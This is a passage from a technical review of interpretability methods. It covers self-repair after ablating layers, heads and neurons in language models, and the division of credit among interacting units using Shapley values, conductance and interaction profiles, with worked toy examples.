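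They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is removed and later layers are free to respond, as in an ordinary deletion. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. If a layer adds 2 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6, the later layers must have made up the other 1.4.

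Part of the compensation came from attention. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows two heads for each one cut off, although they admit the comparison is loose because sometimes only one part of the network compensates.

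The rest came from the late MLP layers. In the intact model, these layers often push down the logit of the top answer, and they push less when the attention layer that promoted it is missing. McGrath and colleagues call the pushing down erasure. A small model shows how erasure differs from repair. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the layer under test and f is everything that follows it:

- With complete erasure, f = −x, so y is 0 whether x is present or not.
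- With complete self-repair, f is 0 while x is present and supplies the missing value when x is gone, so y keeps its original value.

Removing x has no total effect in either case. In the erasure case there was no output to preserve, whereas in the self-repair case the later layers restored the output. A deletion score can't distinguish the two cases, but the direct effects of the later layers can.

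Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention contributed more after removals in early layers. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs, and the direct effect of the removed layer accounted for 92% of its variation across prompts.

McGrath and colleagues point out that a model never loses a layer in normal use, so this robustness looks like a waste of parameters. They suggest, but didn't test, that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that still work when a component fails. Removing a whole layer is a drastic edit, and facts about well-known people are a narrow kind of text, so the results may not hold for single units or other text.

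### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, addressed both limitations by removing one attention head at a time on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Most heads do little on most tokens, so they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect.

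For many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, the rest of the network partly compensated when the head was removed, an effect called self-repair. The amount varied widely between tokens. Self-repair could restore most of a head's effect on one token and none of it on another. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even raised the logit of the right answer.

Self-repair also appeared for heads that had no attention or MLP layer after them. All that remained was the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Writing S for the size before the removal and S′ for the size after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

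change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·(original logit) + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect).

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02·15 − 1.02·0.5 = −0.21. Normalisation has restored 0.29 of the lost 0.5, even though no later unit has compensated. The stream tends to shrink because a head that strongly supports the correct token usually writes in the same direction as the other components.

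How often this happens depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, the stream shrank on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise experimenters to avoid zeroing, or to hold the normalisation factor fixed.

They estimate normalisation's share at around 30%, but present the figure only as a rough guide. For each token, they divided the effect of normalisation by the head's direct effect, then capped the result between 0% and 100%. Capping can inflate the average. Values of +50% and −50% average to zero, but capping changes the −50% to 0% and raises the average to 25%. The figure is also a share of the head's direct effect, while their discussion treats it as a share of the self-repair. If the network restores half of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the repair.

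Rushing and Nanda traced some of the remaining repair to individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer, restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons usually lowered the right token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the removal.

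Picking the most helpful neuron separately for each token probably exaggerates how concentrated the repair is, since some neuron will always have moved in the right direction by chance. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer change a little and largely cancel out. The most helpful neurons also vary from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

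Rushing and Nanda offer the iterative inference hypothesis to explain why networks repair themselves. Under this hypothesis, each layer corrects errors that remain in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. If an early head is removed, the error it would have corrected remains, and a later head corrects it instead.

Some observations fit this hypothesis. The backup name movers of GPT-2 Small sometimes move names on ordinary text even when the model is intact. They also start moving names on IOI prompts when they receive the residual stream that the earlier name movers normally read. But Rushing and Nanda call the hypothesis speculative, and it can't describe every head, because heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

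### Finding the heads that take over

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues returned to the IOI task to see whether they could find the backup heads automatically. On their prompts, the intact model's margin was 2.57, and zeroing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, or 11%. Wang and colleagues had reported a 5% drop using mean ablation and different prompts. Zeroing the name movers also raised the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68.

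Gong and colleagues use the conditional test from the previous section, with the three name movers as the main set. A head's score is the size of the change in the logits when they zero it with the name movers already zeroed, minus the size of the change when they zero it alone. Scoring the other 141 heads takes 284 runs per prompt.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and only the first logit rises by 1, the size is 0.8·0.2 = 0.16. If both logits rise by 1, the size is zero, which is right because the softmax probabilities don't change. The method doesn't require the correct answer.

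Gong and colleagues judged the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, while the best method using only the intact network, a version of AtP\*, scored 0.665. Ranking the heads only by their effect after the removal scored 0.758. The subtraction therefore accounts for much of the improvement, because it lowers the rank of heads that were already important before the removal.

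The weighting of the logits matters less, since the AUC was still 0.905 with an unweighted size. A version that compares AtP\* scores before and after the removal reached 0.938. However, the labels favour the method because they partly measure the same thing as the score. Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight backups by their influence after removing the same three heads. A score based on the change in each head's direct effect, which is closer to their procedure, reached 0.971. The high AUC is good evidence that the method can reproduce the earlier finding without being given the answer, but weaker evidence that it finds all the heads that matter.

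The controls are more informative because they test whether removing any three important heads would make the same eight stand out. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

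Normalisation might also have produced the pattern. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their values from the intact network, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, and the AUC rose to 0.983 because the other heads grew less.

They then tested whether the heads' response preserved the margin. After removing the name movers, they held the eight backups at their intact-model outputs so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding the method's own top eight lowered it by 0.90, and holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. The top eight seem to compensate at least as much as the eight on the original list. But this test can detect only heads whose output changes. In the saturating network, b supplies the entire output once a is removed, but its activation stays the same, so holding it there would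 make no difference.

Gong and colleagues also checked whether adding the top eight heads to the circuit makes it respond to losing the name movers more like the full model does. Incompleteness is the difference between the two responses. For example, if the loss lowers the margin by 0.28 in the full model and by 0.75 in the circuit, the incompleteness is 0.47, which was the value for the circuit without backups. It was 0.24 with the top eight heads added, 0.30 with the documented backups added, and 0.50 with random heads added.

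A lower incompleteness doesn't prove that the heads are the right ones. The eight heads with the largest effect after the removal had an even lower incompleteness, 0.18, yet holding them at their intact outputs barely changed the margin, so they were doing almost none of the repair. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers together with the method's top eight heads and compared the resulting margin with the margin after removing the documented backups. The two differed by 0.99, only a little better than the 1.24 for random heads. The full output probabilities matched much more closely.

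Evidence from further tests and other models is positive but modest. In 12 further tests on four kinds of head, the score agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, adding the selected heads to a circuit always beat adding random ones, and in five of the eight it also beat adding the next-strongest heads of the same type.

### Removal as a dose

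All these experiments compare a network with and without some component. If a later unit contributes more after the removal, the comparison can't show whether that unit would switch on suddenly or contribute steadily more as the component was weakened. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu therefore vary the strength of the disturbance gradually.

The task is to judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. The experiments covered 7- to 9-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and used only pairs that the model judged correctly. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement reduced the total margin by 53% to 57%.

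The dose λ describes how much of the original signal is left in a core neuron. Let m be the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the present statement. A dose of λ sets the activation to

m − ½·λ·Δ.

A dose of λ = 1 leaves the neuron at its own value, λ = 0 sets it to the midpoint between its value and its partner's, and λ = −1 sets it to its partner's value. Any replacement value corresponds to some dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, activations of 3, 2 and 1 are doses of 1, 0 and −1, so zeroing the neuron is a dose of −2, well beyond a full swap. For the false statement, zeroing it is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the original signal instead of removing it.

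The dose can become extreme if the activation hardly varies. With activations of 5.1 and 4.9, zeroing gives a dose of −50 for one statement and +50 for the other. The neurons in Yavuz's study of capital cities presumably received very large doses, since their activations were nearly constant. Unlike zero, the mean usually lies near the midpoint.

Ahmad and colleagues measure how a later unit responds by nesting one intervention inside another. They set the core to the same dose λ on a statement and on its partner. With the core still at that dose, they replace the later unit's activation on the statement with its value on the partner. The resulting fall in the margin is the unit's contribution, E(λ). The core has the same dose in both of the runs they compare, so its own effect on the margin cancels. The unit supports the original verdict if E is positive and opposes it if E is negative.

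They chose the units from the weights alone, before applying any dose, by looking for outputs that strongly raise or lower words such as "true", "false" or "fake". Some units were MLP neurons, while others were parts of attention heads or fixed combinations of a layer's outputs. The core could reach 81 of them. For doses between −1 and 1, Ahmad and colleagues propose the law

E(λ) = own + γ·λ.

Here "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. They call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight, because it supports the verdict more as the core supports it less. They call a unit with a positive γ a relay.

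One Gemma neuron that promotes the word "wrong" is an example. Its contributions for true and false statements sum to −2.14 in the intact model (λ = 1), where it opposes the verdict, and to +1.09 after a full swap of the core (λ = −1), where it supports the verdict. The line through these two points is E(λ) = −0.52 − 1.61·λ.

Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, a ratio that may depend more on which units were chosen than on the models. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The median error was at most 9% of a unit's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. Each unit needed one intercept for true statements and another for false ones. With a single intercept, the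 predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing the average.

The weights partly predict the size of γ. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core neuron's outgoing weights line up with the later unit's incoming weights, relative to 2,000 random sets of incoming weights in the same layer. The rank correlation between this alignment and |γ| was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the alignment predicts the size of the unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it may reflect how influential a unit is in general. It doesn't predict the sign of γ, which distinguishes a counterweight from a relay.

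Normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response in the three models Ahmad and colleagues checked. On false statements, the Gemma neuron's contribution went from opposition (−0.72) to support (+0.61) after the swap. Normalisation scaled outputs up by about 8%, which alone would have made the opposition slightly stronger, since positive scaling can't change a contribution's sign.

This is consistent with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, because they measured a single logit. Scaling up by 2% adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but only 0.06 to a margin of 3. Swapping values between two nearly identical statements also changes the size of the residual stream less than inserting values from unrelated text does.

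The same units respond in the models' base versions, before instruction tuning, so the behaviour comes from the original training. The behaviour carries over only partly to other disturbances. Ahmad and colleagues also tested a learned change applied at every layer, both alone and combined with the swap. Of 31 units that were inactive or opposed the verdict in the intact model, 15 supported it under all three disturbances.

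The law's main limitation is that it rests mostly on one task, one position in the text and units chosen for their recognisable vocabulary. The response also levels off beyond a full swap, so the line can't be extended to the large doses that zeroing often produces. On the IOI task, the law held for seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in GPT-2 Small, and all seven were counterweights.

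### Recruited or released?

Gong and colleagues describe a backup as a dormant part that becomes active when the main part fails. Ahmad and colleagues think that nothing is activated. On their account, the later unit was already counteracting the core, and a deletion only stops that counteraction. A unit can fit both descriptions.

Unit b in the saturating network does. Suppose x = 1 and an experimenter lowers a gradually from 1 to 0. With b in place the output stays at 1, and without b the output equals a, so b contributes 1 − a. If the partner input is x = 0, a dose of λ sets a to (1 + λ)/2, and b's contribution is

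E(λ) = ½ − ½·λ.

In the intact network, where λ = 1, this is exactly zero, so b is dormant. But b also follows the law, with γ = −½, so it is a counterweight too. The same is true of the example in Gong and colleagues' proof, y = q + (1 − q)·b, where the backup's contribution grows linearly as q falls.

"Dormant" describes the unit's contribution at λ = 1, and γ describes how that contribution changes with the dose. A counterweight is dormant when its own + γ is zero. The real disagreement is over whether the compensating units oppose the answer in the intact model, and whether they respond to a small disturbance or only to a large one.

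Whether units oppose the verdict in the intact model differs between tasks. Several units in the true-or-false task clearly do, as do the late MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues studied and many of the neurons that Rushing and Nanda found. "Release" is a good description of what happens to them.

It fits the eight backup heads less well. Their combined direct contribution was already positive in the intact model, at +0.57, and it roughly tripled to +1.68 after the removal. Seven IOI heads are counterweights, but that doesn't change this, because a head can have a negative slope and still contribute positively. If the removal amounted to a dose of −1, a line through the two values would be about 1.13 − 0.56·λ, which stays positive over the whole range. (These are direct contributions, which may differ from the nested measure.) "Dormant" is also too strong for heads that together contribute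 0.57 to the margin and move names on ordinary text.

The shape of the response is harder to determine. It can't be determined by comparing only two states, because a straight line fits any two points. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew as they removed one, two and then three name movers, which suggests a graded response, though they measured it only in coarse steps.

The held-out doses are a finer test, but they don't rule out a switch either. A unit's contribution could stay at zero as the dose falls from 1 to 0, then rise steadily to 0.5 at a dose of −1. A line fitted at 1, 0 and −1 would miss that contribution by only 0.04 at each half dose, or 8% of its range, which is about the median error that Ahmad and colleagues report. They also report that adding a quadratic term barely changes γ, but when the doses are symmetrical around zero, that term hardly affects the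 slope even if the response is strongly curved.

In Ahmad and colleagues' models with two core neurons, disturbing both at low doses moved the later units by more than the sum of disturbing each alone. This suggests some nonlinearity, because the two effects would have added up exactly if the later units responded in strict proportion to both neurons. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the fact that when they disturb only one neuron, the other still carries part of the signal.

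Testing several doses between 1 and 0 would distinguish a switch from a proportional response, because a switch would stay flat at those doses while a proportional response would already be changing. Applying the same doses to the backup name movers one at a time would also show which of them help, oppose or do nothing before the damage.

It is also unclear how much self-repair the law can explain. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, the counterweights restored 6% to 11% of the margin that the swap had destroyed. This is far below the 70% that McGrath and colleagues measured after removing whole layers, although the tasks, models and interventions all differed.

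## Can credit be divided among interacting units?

Because the units interact, the effects of deleting each one separately don't add up to the joint effect of deleting them together. At x = 1, the joint effect is 1 in both the saturating network, y = ReLU(a+b) − ReLU(a+b−1), and the threshold network, y = ReLU(a+b−1). Giving each unit a share of the joint effect as its score requires a rule for dividing that effect.

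The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a reward among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are units. Let V(S) be the network's output, or its accuracy, when the units in the set S are intact and the experimenter has ablated all the others. Now start with every unit ablated and restore them one at a time. The Shapley value φ_i is the change in V when unit i comes back, averaged over all possible orders:

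φ_i = average over all orders of [V(P and i) − V(P)],

where P is the set of units restored before i.

Two units can be restored in only two orders. In the saturating network, restoring a raises the output from 0 to 1 if a comes first and does nothing if b is already there, so its average contribution is ½. In the threshold network, restoring a does nothing if a comes first and raises the output from 0 to 1 if b is already there, so the average is again ½. Unit b also gets ½ in both networks. The shares now add up to 1, as they should, but the Shapley values are the same for a network in which either unit suffices and one that needs both.

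### Why the shares come out equal

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) sets out four conditions that only this formula, the Shapley value, meets. The shares must add up to the whole effect. A unit that doesn't change the performance, whichever other units are present, must get zero. Two units that have the same effect when added to any set of the other units must get equal shares. If the experimenter adds two performance measures together, such as the scores on two test images, each unit's share of the total must be the sum of its shares of the two measures.

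The proof starts with a measure that is 1 if every unit in some group R is intact and 0 otherwise. Removing a unit outside R never changes this measure, so those units get no credit, and the units in R are interchangeable, so each gets 1/|R|. Any other measure is a weighted sum of such measures, with only one possible set of weights, so the rule about adding measures determines every unit's share.

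The value also has a simple expression in terms of the interactions I(T) defined earlier:

φ_i = Σ_(T containing i) I(T)/|T|.

Each unit gets credit for its own deletion effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. For unit a, this credit is 0 + ½·1 = ½ in the saturating network and 1 + ½·(−1) = ½ in the threshold network.

Units a and b are interchangeable in both networks, and their joint effect is 1 in both. Any rule that gives interchangeable units equal credit and divides the whole effect between them must therefore assign each unit ½ in both networks, so no such rule can distinguish the two networks.

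### Deletion and insertion as bounds

An ordinary deletion effect is a unit's marginal effect when it is added last, after all the others. An insertion effect is its marginal effect when it is added first, to a fully ablated network. The Shapley value averages over these two positions and all those in between, so under some conditions it lies between the deletion and insertion effects, which are both easy to measure.

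Suppose the network has diminishing returns, meaning that a unit's marginal effect can only shrink or stay the same as more units join. Any set P that comes before unit i contains the empty set and lies within the set of all other units. The marginal effect of i after P is therefore at most its insertion effect and at least its deletion effect. An average of numbers in a range stays in that range, so

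deletion effect ≤ φ_i ≤ insertion effect.

With increasing returns, a unit's marginal effect never shrinks as other units join, so its deletion effect is at least as large as its Shapley value, which is at least as large as its insertion effect. In the saturating network, which has diminishing returns, unit a has a deletion effect of 0, a Shapley value of ½ and an insertion effect of 1. In the threshold network, which has increasing returns, these values are 1, ½ and 0.

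The bounds can be far apart, as with the GPT-2 Small head that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found mattered far more when inserted than when deleted. The inequalities can also fail if the network has neither diminishing nor increasing returns throughout. For example, if the output is 1 when at least two of three units are active and 0 otherwise, each unit's deletion and insertion effects are both 0. But each unit's Shapley value is ⅓, because adding it changes the output from 0 to 1 when it is added second, which happens in a third of the possible orders.

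### Sampling the orders

Ten units already have about 3.6 million orders, so experimenters usually draw orders at random:

1. Put the units in a random order.
2. Start from the intact network and remove the units in that order, measuring V after each removal.
3. Credit each unit with the drop that its removal causes.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

Each order takes about as many runs of the test set as there are units, and so does measuring the effect of deleting each unit on its own. A thousand orders therefore take about a thousand times as many runs as a full set of deletion scores. If every measurement uses the same test items, the credits within each order add up exactly to the joint effect, so their averages across orders do too, even when the individual estimates are still rough.

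The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In the saturating network, a's credit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.5, and 100 orders give a standard error of 0.05. If we know only that every credit lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 74,000 orders to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. Most units in a large network need far fewer because their credits barely vary.

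### From lesion studies to multi-perturbation analysis

Neuroscientists have long disabled parts of a nervous system to find out what they do. But disabling one part at a time can miss a part's contribution if another part can take over its work. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, therefore calculated Shapley values from experiments that disable several parts at once. They applied this multi-perturbation analysis to a model of the neurons that control a lamprey's swimming, and to experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

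Biologists can rarely test every combination, so the method trains a predictor on the available experiments and uses it to estimate the missing results. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) uses results for 21 of the 32 combinations of five yeast genes, and for 31 of the 256 combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Tested on one held-out experiment at a time, the predictor explained 79.6% of the variation for yeast and 65% to 80% for the worm.

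Kaufman and colleagues argue that the Shapley values are more accurate than the individual predictions because errors tend to cancel when averaged. That holds if the predictor is unbiased, which is hard to check when the results for nearly nine tenths of the worm combinations are predictions.

In the worm, a neuron pair called ASE was the most important for finding each of the four chemicals tested. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, which means worms did better on average without it. It also suppressed ASE, which contributed less to finding three of the chemicals when ASH was intact.

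The yeast data show the bounds at work. The genes help cells survive ultraviolet light, and Kaufman and colleagues summarised the results in a formula for survival, leaving out the smallest terms:

RAD18·(0.26·REV3 + 0.17·RAD24 + 0.12·ELG1 + 0.20·REV3·RAD24 + 0.15·REV3·ELG1 + 0.10·RAD24·ELG1).

Each gene counts as 1 if it is intact and 0 if it is knocked out. Every term in the formula requires at least two intact genes, and no term is negative, so the formula has increasing returns. No gene raises survival by itself, so all the insertion effects are 0. The deletion effects of the four genes, in order of appearance, are 1, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.37. They add up to 2.45, although survival can fall by at most 1. Splitting each term equally among its genes gives Shapley values of 0.425, 0.247, 0.185 and 0.143. These add up to 1, and each lies between the gene's insertion and deletion effects.

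### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to large image classifiers. Their main network, Inception-v3, has 17,216 convolutional filters before its final layer. They ablated each filter by fixing its output at its mean and measured accuracy on random batches of 128 images.

Two shortcuts made this computationally feasible. Removing about 10% of the filters at random ruins the network, so they stopped working through each order once accuracy fell below a threshold and gave the remaining filters zero credit. They also sought only the top 100 filters. After each order they updated a confidence interval for every filter, then continued sampling only those whose interval contained the 100th-largest value. In SqueezeNet, a smaller network, this sampling method needed about an eleventh of the usual samples and gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.988.

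Removing the ten highest-scoring filters lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Removing filters chosen for a single class, such as zebras or carousels, also lowered accuracy on that class more than removing filters chosen by weight size, response size or single deletion effect. This comparison matters most for deletion scores, but each class had only 25 test images, so one image changes the accuracy by four percentage points.

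The method works for any performance measure. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to a SqueezeNet that classifies faces by gender, looking for filters with negative values on a test set balanced by gender and skin colour. Removing those filters raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters on half of the images and measured accuracy on the other half, so the improvement isn't just overfitting to the images used for scoring.

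Another experiment scored Inception-v3's filters by how much they helped an attacker who makes tiny changes to images. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. The network remained vulnerable to a new attack designed to account for the missing filters.

The calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines. Ghorbani and Zou removed units in 3,000 orders, usually stopping before 1,500 removals. That makes at most about 4.5 million measurements of accuracy, each on 128 images, although the paper reports 45 million forward passes.

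Even so, the scores of ordinary filters are imprecise. With 3,000 orders and the paper's settings, the error bound is at least about 0.0023, whereas the average filter's share of the accuracy is about 0.00004 (0.74/17,216). Ghorbani and Zou think the bound is too pessimistic, and the close match with full sampling in SqueezeNet supports their view. But the guarantee covers only separating a few strong filters from the rest.

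Trimming units with low Shapley values requires particular care, because duplicates share credit. If any one of 100 identical units is enough to produce an output of 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.01. A unit that independently adds 0.05 ranks above all of them, so removing the lowest-ranked units first could delete all 100 duplicates and lose their output of 1.

### Heads, layers and experts

For language models, researchers often choose players larger than single neurons, which keeps the number of combinations down. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides an attention head's importance among its query, key and value. Each of the three comes from either the original prompt or a contrasting one, so running all eight combinations gives the exact answer. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) divides a model's performance among its layers. It trains a small network to predict the scores of untested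 combinations, much as Kaufman and colleagues did for genes. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses single neurons, applying Ghorbani and Zou's sampling method to find the important ones in networks that learn a series of tasks.

Scoring units separately on each task can reveal contributions that an average would hide. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) scored the attention heads of XLM-R, a multilingual model, on 15 languages. One head had a positive value for Swahili and strongly negative values for the other 14. The Shapley value for a sum of measures is the sum of the separate values, so this head's score on all the languages together would be negative, and removing it on that basis would hurt Swahili. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) scores heads separately by grammatical phenomenon. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*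 (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) goes further and computes each unit's contribution to each output pixel, token or logit.

Another way to save computation is to ignore interactions among three or more units, as *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) does for heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama. Its formula adds what a head contributes alone to half of each pairwise interaction term involving that head. If an output requires any one, any two or all three of three units, each unit's true Shapley value is ⅓, but the shortened formula gives 0, 1 and 0 respectively. The paper also calculates V from the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, so its values don't measure how removing a head changes the model's output.

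### Conductance

Instead of removing units, an experimenter can change the input gradually and record which units carry the resulting change in the output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and blend it step by step into the real input x. At a point α of the way along, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). The conductance of hidden unit i is

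∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h_i)·(dh_i/dα) dα.

This method multiplies the change in the unit's activation at each small step by the output's sensitivity to that activation, then adds up the results. It builds on integrated gradients, which divides the same change in the output among the inputs. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) still uses integrated gradients as a comparison for attention heads and MLP neurons.

The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the total change in the output, y(x) − y(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule, by which the change in the output at each step is the sum of the units' contributions at that step. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) compares completeness to the requirement that people who share a cost together pay all of it. Completeness holds only if every route from input to output passes through the layer. In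 a transformer, the residual stream bypasses each MLP block, so the conductances of one block's neurons generally account for only part of the change.

With x′ = 0 and x = 1, a and b rise together from 0 to 1 in both small networks. The output's slope with respect to a is 1 until a reaches 0.5 and 0 after that in the saturating network, while in the threshold network it is 0 first and then 1. Both slopes integrate to ½, so conductance gives the same tie as the Shapley value. a receives its credit early in the saturating network and late in the threshold network, but summing the steps discards that difference.

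Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance in an image classifier by deleting, one at a time, the ten filters with the highest conductance on 100 images. The average correlation between conductance and the drop in the predicted class's score was 0.79, compared with 0.92 for activation times gradient and 0.07 for activation alone. They consider the 0.92 somewhat artificial, because deleting one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. That explanation is fair, but it also means this test gives no reason to prefer conductance for predicting the effects of deletion. Deleting high-conductance filters together did have a large effect, since an average of 3.7 deletions was enough to change the network's answer.

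They also used the scores to choose filters for a new five-class classifier. With five filters, conductance gave an average accuracy of 68.9% over four sets of classes, compared with 56.9% for activation times gradient. With twenty filters, the gap narrowed to about three percentage points. This test measures how much information the filters carry about the class. Hayne and colleagues' probes showed that the original network does not necessarily use such information.

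In Ghorbani and Zou's comparison, reducing Inception-v3 to chance accuracy required removing about twice as many filters when they were ranked by conductance as when they were ranked by Neuron Shapley. Removing the top ten carousel filters left 64% accuracy on carousels with the conductance ranking and 20% with the Shapley ranking. The two methods used similar amounts of compute. However, the test removed filters jointly, and Shapley values average over the effects of such removals, while conductance is calculated without them.

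### What counts as absent?

The results of both methods depend on the state they compare the network with. For conductance, that state is the baseline input, x′. If x′ is 0.5 instead of 0, the saturating network's output is already 1 at the start of the path, so there is no change in output to divide and both conductances are 0. In the threshold network, the output still rises from 0 to 1, and each unit still gets ½.

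How the two networks' Shapley values compare depends on the replacement value. Suppose x is 0 or 1 equally often and the experimenter ablates each unit by setting it to its mean of 0.5. At x = 1, the Shapley values are then 0 in the saturating network and ½ in the threshold network, as with the new baseline input. They differ only because two half-active units are enough to give the saturating network its full output. The axioms determine only how to divide a total, so the experimenter still has to choose which total to divide.

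In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) accept that the choice of replacement defines what the method measures, and recommend reporting how much the results change with other replacements. This is sensible, though it adds computation to a method that already requires a lot.

### Networks that never occur

A Shapley value gives equal weight to every position in the order, so half the weight falls on networks with more than half their units missing. A trained network never runs in that state, and we may learn little about the intact network from how it behaves there. Deleting a single unit also creates an artificial state, but usually a much less extreme one.

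The problem is less serious in Inception-v3 than it looks. Removing a tenth of the filters ruins the network, so a filter earns credit only when it is among roughly the first tenth removed in a random order. Its score is in effect its average contribution to lightly damaged networks, divided by about ten. Those networks may still be missing more than a thousand filters. Someone who studies brain injuries or failing chips may want exactly this average, because partial networks do occur in those cases.

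They also occur in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. *SHAPE* (2026) scores experts using the groups formed by this routing. This avoids most of the artificial combinations, but the uniqueness proof relies on all possible groups, so it doesn't apply to a score that uses only some of them. If routing never selects *a* without *b*, we cannot tell from the observed groups what *a* would do alone.

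Conductance avoids partial networks by running the whole network on blended inputs, which keeps the hidden activations consistent with one another. But the blends are unusual inputs. Few networks are trained on photographs at 30% brightness, and a blend halfway between two sentences may not correspond to any sentence.

### One number for a joint effect

The simplest way to distinguish the two small networks, which have the same Shapley values, is to report the insertion and deletion effects as well. For unit a, the insertion effect is 1 and the deletion effect is 0 in the saturating network, and these values are reversed in the threshold network. If both effects are near zero but the Shapley value isn't, as when an output needs any two of three units, the unit must affect the output when some but not all of the other units are present.

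Interaction indices extend the Shapley value to pairs, but they have a similar difficulty with larger groups. Aghilar and colleagues prove this for an output that is 1 when an odd number of three binary inputs are on. When random values replace the missing inputs, no single input or pair affects the average prediction, so the whole effect belongs to the three together. Some indices, such as Shapley–Taylor, give every pair a score of zero. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, spread the three-way effect over the pairs, giving them scores of ¼ or −¼ even though there is no pairwise effect. The proof covers only this example, and they say it is not a universal impossibility result.

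They propose a profile of three numbers based on a unit's marginal effect, or gain, alongside different sets of other units. The unique part is the unit's smallest gain, the redundant part is its gain alone minus its smallest gain, and the synergistic part is its largest gain minus its gain alone. Unit a has the profile (0, 1, 0) in the saturating network and (0, 0, 1) in the threshold network, so the two cases are no longer tied.

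Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 subsets of ten attention heads in GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing between two names. One name mover, head 10.0, had a gain of −0.235 with none of the other nine heads present but up to 0.783 with the best combination of them, so a score for the head by itself would have hidden its usefulness. They equate the head's gain alone with its ordinary activation-patching score. But by their definition, the other nine heads are absent when that gain is measured, so it is an insertion effect, and the head's deletion effect could be quite different.

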